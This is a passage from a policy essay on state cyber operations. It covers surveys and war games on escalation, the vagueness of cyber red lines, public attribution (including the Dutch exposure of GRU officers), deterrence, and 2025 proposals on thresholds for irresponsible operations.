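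Healey and Jervis also saw signs that the contest was intensifying. The US military's central cyber force grew from about 25 people in 1998 to more than 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 by 2018, while states moved from espionage to attacks on power grids and elections. Healey and Jervis conceded that they could prove few of these incidents were retaliation for earlier ones. They noted that hardly any research had measured which actions lead to which responses over time.

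Researchers have tried to fill the gap with surveys and war games. *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (Atlantic Council, 2019), by Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano, reports one of the larger surveys. Between December 2018 and January 2019, they asked 1,000 adults in each of the United States, Russia and Israel to advise one of two invented countries, Green and Purple, which were nuclear-armed rivals with a territorial dispute and a recent history of crises. The researchers varied whether a cyber incident had set off the new crisis and whether Green could respond by cyber means. After they removed incomplete answers, 2,993 responses remained.

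| Respondents | De-escalate | Respond proportionally | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.0% | 51.2% | 9.9% |
| Russia | 51.0% | 33.2% | 15.8% |
| Israel | 47.1% | 47.4% | 5.5% |

Escalation was the least popular choice in all three countries. Neither the cyber incident nor the cyber options seemed to change how often people chose it, except in Russia, where respondents with cyber options leaned more towards de-escalation. Among Americans who wanted a proportional response, 110 chose a show of military force when they had no cyber options, compared with 66 when they did. This fits the idea that cyber operations can replace more dangerous ones.

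The survey cannot show that using cyber operations calms a crisis. Respondents proposed a strategy for Green, but nobody answered for Purple, so the researchers could not see whether a cyber response would have provoked it. Members of the public facing a fictional crisis for the first time may also choose differently from leaders under pressure. An Institute for Defense Analyses paper described Jensen and Valeriano's claims about de-escalation as "extrapolations rather than direct findings". The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* added that nobody had experience of cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers.

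Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider surveyed the American public about attacks that did the same damage by different means. As Healey and Jervis recount, respondents judged the destruction of a power plant, for instance, less severe when the attacker used cyber means, and were more reluctant to retaliate with force. Kreps and Schneider saw a firebreak, a gap that keeps cyber conflict from spreading into war. Healey and Jervis worried that a rival who believes Americans will tolerate even a destructive cyber attack has less reason not to try one.

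### Unclear limits as a cause

None of these surveys varied how clearly a state had stated its limits, so they do not show whether Smeets's vague and sweeping prohibition makes escalation more likely. The argument that it does is mainly theoretical. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), by Forrest Morgan and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, distinguishes deliberate escalation from inadvertent escalation, in which a state does something it considers harmless but its rival does not. According to Fischerkeller and Harknett's summary of the book, one cause of inadvertent escalation is a threshold that the other side does not know about, and the remedy is for all sides to make their thresholds clearer. In their February 2019 essay, they also listed ambiguity about acceptable operations as one way agreed competition could break down.

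Uncertainty about an intruder's purpose could have a similar effect. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, noted that existing studies found little correlation between cyber attacks and escalation, but thought that a state might discover spying in its networks during a crisis, mistake it for preparation for an attack, and strike first. They concluded that this risk could not be dismissed in a future crisis between the United States and China. Clearer red lines would only partly reduce the risk, because two states that agreed to allow spying but not sabotage could still be unable to tell which one they had found.

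Schneider's later work complicates the assumption that uncertainty is dangerous. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), based on a war game with 580 players on cyber operations and nuclear weapons, emphasizes the role of confidence, some of it perhaps misplaced, over uncertainty and fear. In an interview about *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), an article in the Texas National Security Review, Schneider said she had expected uncertainty about cyber operations to drive escalation in her games, but it made players anxious and slowed them down. Players who received their own cyber capabilities often became more confident. She now worries more about a state that feels sure it can disable a rival's forces by attacking a few crucial points in a network.

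The uncertainty Schneider describes is mostly about what a cyber operation will do and who is behind it, so it does not clearly support the officials who wanted to keep American thresholds vague. Leaders may be cautious when they doubt an attack will work, but not knowing whether a rival will object could just as easily make them bold, and these games were not designed to measure that effect. Her findings do weaken one argument for clear limits, since she knows of very few wars that began through inadvertent escalation, the kind that an unknown red line would cause.

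Clear limits may also be missing when they would be most useful. Healey and Jervis point out that, as far as they knew, Iran had not specifically forbidden the destruction of its uranium-enrichment equipment before the joint American and Israeli Stuxnet attack, yet its reaction should have surprised nobody. The United States had not listed its election systems as critical infrastructure before Russia interfered in 2016, and Obama's warnings to Putin concerned conduct already under way. They argue that because the field changes so quickly, governments may reasonably decide only after an act has happened that it was intolerable.

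## How limits are communicated and made believable

A government that decides an attack was intolerable only after it happens must still tell its rivals and convince them. Smeets explained where such limits come from in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*. States have discussed rules at the United Nations since Russia raised the subject in the late 1990s. Intelligence services also carried over rules from older kinds of spying, since for the United States and its closest partners, hacking was more a growing part of their existing work than a new activity. Governments also signal to each other directly, as Washington did when it confronted Beijing over stolen intellectual property.

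Smeets thought ideas about what is off limits came more from years of practice than from UN regulation. Hayden and Clapper seem to have judged the theft of the American personnel files by what spies have long done, which would explain why they could admire it.

Conduct can teach a rival about limits only if the rival recognises it as deliberate. Smeets recalled that Stuxnet made Iran's centrifuges fail seemingly at random, so many Iranian scientists took the failures for mistakes and some lost their jobs. Even visible attacks may be poor messages. On the security podcast *Between Two Nerds*, The Grugq and Uren (2025) discussed the futility of using aggressive cyber operations to send messages between states. *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* (Hurel and Mott, 2025) describes how Predatory Sparrow, an Israel-linked group that has disrupted Iranian petrol stations and steel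 companies, publicises its attacks and posts screenshots to prove them, which gives Iran the group's own statements to interpret as well as the damage.

### Naming the attacker

A government can also express its objection to an operation by publicly disclosing who was behind it, a practice called public attribution. *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2023) offers governments a framework for deciding when to do this.

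Egloff and Smeets begin with what a government hopes to achieve by publicly naming an attacker. It may want to set a norm by marking some conduct as unacceptable, or to coerce the attacker through shame or by preparing the way for sanctions. It may want to cause friction, since hackers whose tools become public have to spend time and money replacing them. Or it may want to help potential victims defend themselves. Anne Neuberger of the National Security Agency gave this reason for naming Russian military intelligence as the service exploiting a software flaw. She said network administrators have more flaws than they can fix, and they move quickly when they hear that a foreign intelligence service is using one. Egloff and Smeets add two goals that concern the attacker less: building a community of states that see the same threat, and raising the standing of the agencies that made the discovery.

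Egloff and Smeets cite research by Matthew Armelli and colleagues at Columbia University on how disclosures affected nine hacking groups. The disclosures failed to deter similar operations, but the groups paused their activity, which suggests that publicity can cause friction even when it doesn't deter.

Four kinds of consideration then make attribution easier or harder:

- **Intelligence.** A government needs to know which state was responsible as well as who sat at the keyboard. It also has to weigh what it would lose by revealing how it knows, because hackers who learn that someone is watching may change their methods or fall silent.
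- **Severity.** Espionage is a poor starting point for a norm, because most states practise it. Some attackers would also welcome the attention. If Islamic State briefly knocked British government websites offline, an official accusation might only make the group look more dangerous.
- **Geopolitics.** Timing can turn an accusation into leverage. The United States unsealed charges against five Chinese military hackers in May 2014, during preparations for a presidential summit, and so pushed cyber theft up the agenda.
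- **Follow-on action.** An accusation can open the way to sanctions or to condemnation at the UN. A government can also complain in private first and go public later, to show how much it minds.

Egloff and Smeets apply the framework to a Dutch case. On 4 October 2018 the Netherlands announced that it had stopped four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, from hacking the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. At the time of the attempt, the organisation was testing samples from the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in Salisbury, England. The four men had landed in Amsterdam on 10 April with diplomatic passports. Three days later Dutch counter-intelligence caught them in a car near the organisation's headquarters, with a Wi-Fi antenna and specialist hacking equipment.

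The Dutch had caught the men in person, so they could publish passports, photographs and even a receipt for a taxi from the GRU barracks to Moscow airport with little or no harm to their intelligence sources. They could hardly have done this if they had learned of the plan by hacking the GRU. They also kept the affair secret for almost six months and used the time to win support. On the day of the announcement, US prosecutors charged seven GRU officers, and within another day seventeen more states and two international organisations had backed the accusation in some form. The attempted hack did little damage, but it was important because it came in the middle of the dispute over Salisbury.

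Egloff and Smeets nevertheless doubt that the GRU operation exposed by the Dutch was a good case for setting a norm. In their reading, the operation violated the legal protection of diplomatic institutions, but so does much political espionage, and the National Security Agency has gained deep access to UN networks. The Dutch defence minister called the exposure "an unambiguous message" that Russia must refrain from such actions, but Russia could well have asked whether any other state would refrain from them. The exposure makes more sense as a way of disrupting the GRU and rallying allies against it.

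They write, much as Nakasone had argued, that norms can take hold only if states acknowledge violations, but also that more public attribution is not always better. It can cause a government to lose sight of what an attacker is doing, deepen hostility, and show other states a weakness to exploit. They note that some observers think Iran expanded its information operations after seeing how much attention Russia's received in the United States. Hurel and Mott add that naming and shaming may become less effective if used often.

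The claims are consistent if governments choose which cases to call out. Egloff and Smeets suggest calling out acts that a state and its close allies would not want to commit themselves, such as industrial espionage, election hacking and disruptive attacks on critical infrastructure in peacetime. These nearly match the three limits that Smeets had described as the American position before 2018. The theft of the personnel files would not qualify, since Hayden and Clapper both said they would have done the same.

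### Whether threats can deter

According to Egloff and Smeets, most scholars doubt that governments can deter cyber operations or force rivals to stop them. Among the more hopeful, some think deterrence works in cyberspace much as it does elsewhere, and sometimes fails for the same reasons. Others think it could work once strategists understand what is peculiar to computer networks. The sceptics would rather find another strategy, and persistent engagement grew out of this view.

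The dispute is partly about what counts as success. Hurel and Mott of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, explain that strategists who reason from nuclear weapons expect deterrence to stop an action completely. Hurel and Mott would accept slowing and narrowing hostile activity over time. No state has yet suffered a catastrophic nationwide cyber attack, but smaller intrusions are constant. Whether that record is a success depends on whether the goal was to prevent catastrophe or to reduce intrusions, and in either case it is hard to show that threats affected the outcome.

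It is also hard to prove that a threat to use cyber weapons is real. An army can parade its missiles, but revealing details of a cyber capability can help an adversary block it, as Tennant, Nolan and House point out in *Cyber Red Lines*. A hacking tool may stop working once the other side fixes the flaw it exploits. A government can instead threaten sanctions or military force, but its rivals must then believe that it would go that far over a computer intrusion.

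### Precise lines and vague ones

Tennant and colleagues gather several objections to drawing clear lines. A rival can act just below the line, as Rapuano had warned in 2017, or ignore it and force the United States into a response it does not want. A public prohibition may provoke the conduct it forbids, since people can react badly to being told what not to do. Research also suggests that a country's reputation may suffer if it does not respond when its line is crossed. In favour of red lines, Tennant and colleagues argue that they can fill gaps where international law is absent or disputed. They also report the view that red lines work best when both sides accept them, as Obama and Xi did, at least on paper, in their 2015 agreement.

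The alternative, which the Obama administration defended in 2015, is to keep thresholds vague and leaders free to decide. Eisenmann (2025), in *The Lawful Losers*, calls this "instrumental ambiguity" and doubts that it works well in cyberspace, where operations are fast and hard to see and adversaries often read vagueness as hesitation. Adversaries can then exploit the uncertainty by staying below the level that might bring a military response.

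Rivals can operate below a vague line as well as below a precise one. The argument for vagueness is that they may keep a greater distance from a line they cannot see. A cautious government might do so, but a bolder one may advance until somebody reacts, treating each unanswered step as permission. A vague line therefore depends on enforcement at least as much as a precise one does, because a rival with no stated rule can learn only from past reactions.

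### Limits stated since 2019

At their June 2021 summit in Geneva, President Biden gave Putin a list of 16 kinds of critical infrastructure that he said should be off limits to attack. He also said the United States would respond with its own cyber capabilities if Russia broke these rules. US policy recognises 16 critical sectors, including energy, dams, communications and the defence industry. Private firms run about 90 percent of this infrastructure, according to Tennant and colleagues.

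Biden's list was clear about which targets were off limits but much less clear about which acts were. Smeets told Hear This Idea that an attack on critical infrastructure can mean anything from taking down an oil company's website to closing its pipelines. When criminals hacked the US fuel company Colonial Pipeline, a month before the Geneva summit, they reached its billing system but not the pipeline's controls. The company shut the pipeline down itself, partly as a precaution and partly because it could no longer bill customers. The list left unclear which of these acts would count as an attack on the energy sector, and whether a rival could go on spying on arms manufacturers.

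NATO's leaders were even vaguer. Two days before the Geneva summit, they declared that significant hostile cyber activities might, in certain circumstances, together amount to an armed attack. They would decide case by case whether to invoke Article 5, the alliance's commitment to collective defence, so a rival cannot know in advance which intrusion would cross the threshold. Smeets had found the same cumulative reasoning in American strategy, where it applied to activity below the threshold of armed attack.

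The first serious test came in 2022, when Albania, a NATO member, suffered an Iranian cyber attack. Albania considered invoking Article 5 but decided against it. Hurel and Mott report that it instead broke off diplomatic relations with Iran, the first time any country had done so over a cyber attack. The response showed Iran what Albania would do, but little about where NATO's threshold lay.

The American response to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, dealt with a different kind of operation. In February 2024 US agencies warned that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had gained lasting access to American critical infrastructure, including communications, transport, energy and water. Such access, which specialists call pre-positioning, makes later sabotage possible. Hurel and Mott write that governments usually respond with public condemnation, technical warnings and repairs. Repairs close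 one way in but don't discourage the intruder from looking for another. Condemnation can justify later retaliation, but it may also embolden a rival, especially when the accuser calls the conduct unacceptable but cannot call it illegal.

In 2019 Smeets observed that US officials were less vocal about the probing of critical infrastructure than about their established red lines, and Miller and Pollard thought that states tolerated breaking into networks to prepare for a later attack. The condemnation of Volt Typhoon's pre-positioning therefore seems to add a new prohibition. This is awkward for Washington, which has reportedly placed offensive tools in Russia's power grid and so fails the test of condemning only what it would not do itself.

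American officials in 2025 talked mostly about what the United States would do. Emily Goldman, by then a senior strategist at the National Security Agency, told a NATO conference in May that the United States wanted to act first against opponents, "to constrain their options before they act". At a meeting in Paris that spring, a National Security Council official suggested that the United States might kill hostile actors in the commercial hacking industry. Hurel and Mott report both statements. A rival government could not work out from either one which of its own operations the United States would still accept, so Smeets's 2019 complaint applied to them as well.

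### Two proposals from 2025

*Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), published by the European technology policy organisation Interface, is an attempt to supply the missing detail. It draws on 34 interviews, a survey and a workshop to define seven "red flags" for operations below the level of armed conflict. It proposes that attackers avoid raising these flags and that victims respond firmly when an attacker raises one. The table lists each flag beside the three limits that US officials had stated before 2018.

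| Red flag | Example from Interface | Did the earlier US limits cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm, injury or death | None so far | Yes, on a large scale |
| Widespread psychological harm | Disruption of Iranian petrol stations | No |
| Intervention in domestic politics | Leaks during the 2016 US election | In part |
| Physical disruption or destruction | Power cuts for about 225,000 customers in Ukraine | Yes, if severe |
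| Preparation to disrupt civilian services | Intrusions into US energy and water systems | No |
| Preparation of the military battleground | Disabling of Syrian radar before an airstrike | No |
| Lack or loss of operational control | Self-spreading malware that hit systems worldwide | No |

Interface's list is longer than the limits of 2016, although it has no flag for the commercial theft that Obama and Xi agreed to stop. It covers much less than the general prohibition that Smeets inferred from the 2018 strategy. Interface accepts most political espionage, and usually doesn't count even intrusions into defence contractors as preparing the battleground. This would leave a rival with many useful operations.

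Of Smeets's two test cases, the attack on GitHub is easier to place within these boundaries. It would raise few flags, though its use of bystanders' browsers comes close to a loss of control. The theft of the personnel files is harder to place because it looks like ordinary espionage, but Interface counts the theft of 1.5 million people's health records as widespread psychological harm, partly because the public noticed. By that reasoning, an otherwise tolerable theft could become irresponsible because the victim announced it.

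Interface also admits that it is often impossible to tell whether an intruder means to disrupt a system. It therefore looks at the target and the tools, such as malware built for industrial machinery, and treats any operation against an electricity grid as irresponsible. This is easier to apply than Smeets's reading of the 2018 strategy, which excluded anything that might prove harmful later. But Interface adds that several operations may together cross a threshold that none crosses alone, which leaves some uncertainty about where the limit lies.

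Interface's demand for firm responses would be hard to meet. It allows deliberate inaction only in rare cases and gives all seven flags equal weight. States have respected the first flag, as a commentary in Lawfare notes, but they have repeatedly raised the other six. Interface's examples include the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges, so the United States could not enforce the whole list without condemning an operation widely attributed to it.

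Hurel and Mott want Western governments to signal their red lines more credibly while keeping enough ambiguity to judge each case on its merits. They concede that ambiguity may itself deter and that it leaves room to de-escalate, but it can also make signals less believable. They are most concerned about medium-severity intrusions, many of which now get no response or get one months late. They recommend responding to these faster, using diplomatic and economic measures as well as cyber operations, with a separate strategy for each rival. They also suggest that governments consider whether to declare that pre-positioning in certain critical systems amounts to a threat of force.

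This could make existing limits more believable, but it would probably also add new ones, because a rival that reads countermeasures as Smeets did would conclude that more of its operations were now forbidden. Separate strategies might give Moscow and Beijing clearer messages about their own conduct, but if those messages differed, other states would find it harder to tell which limits applied to everyone.
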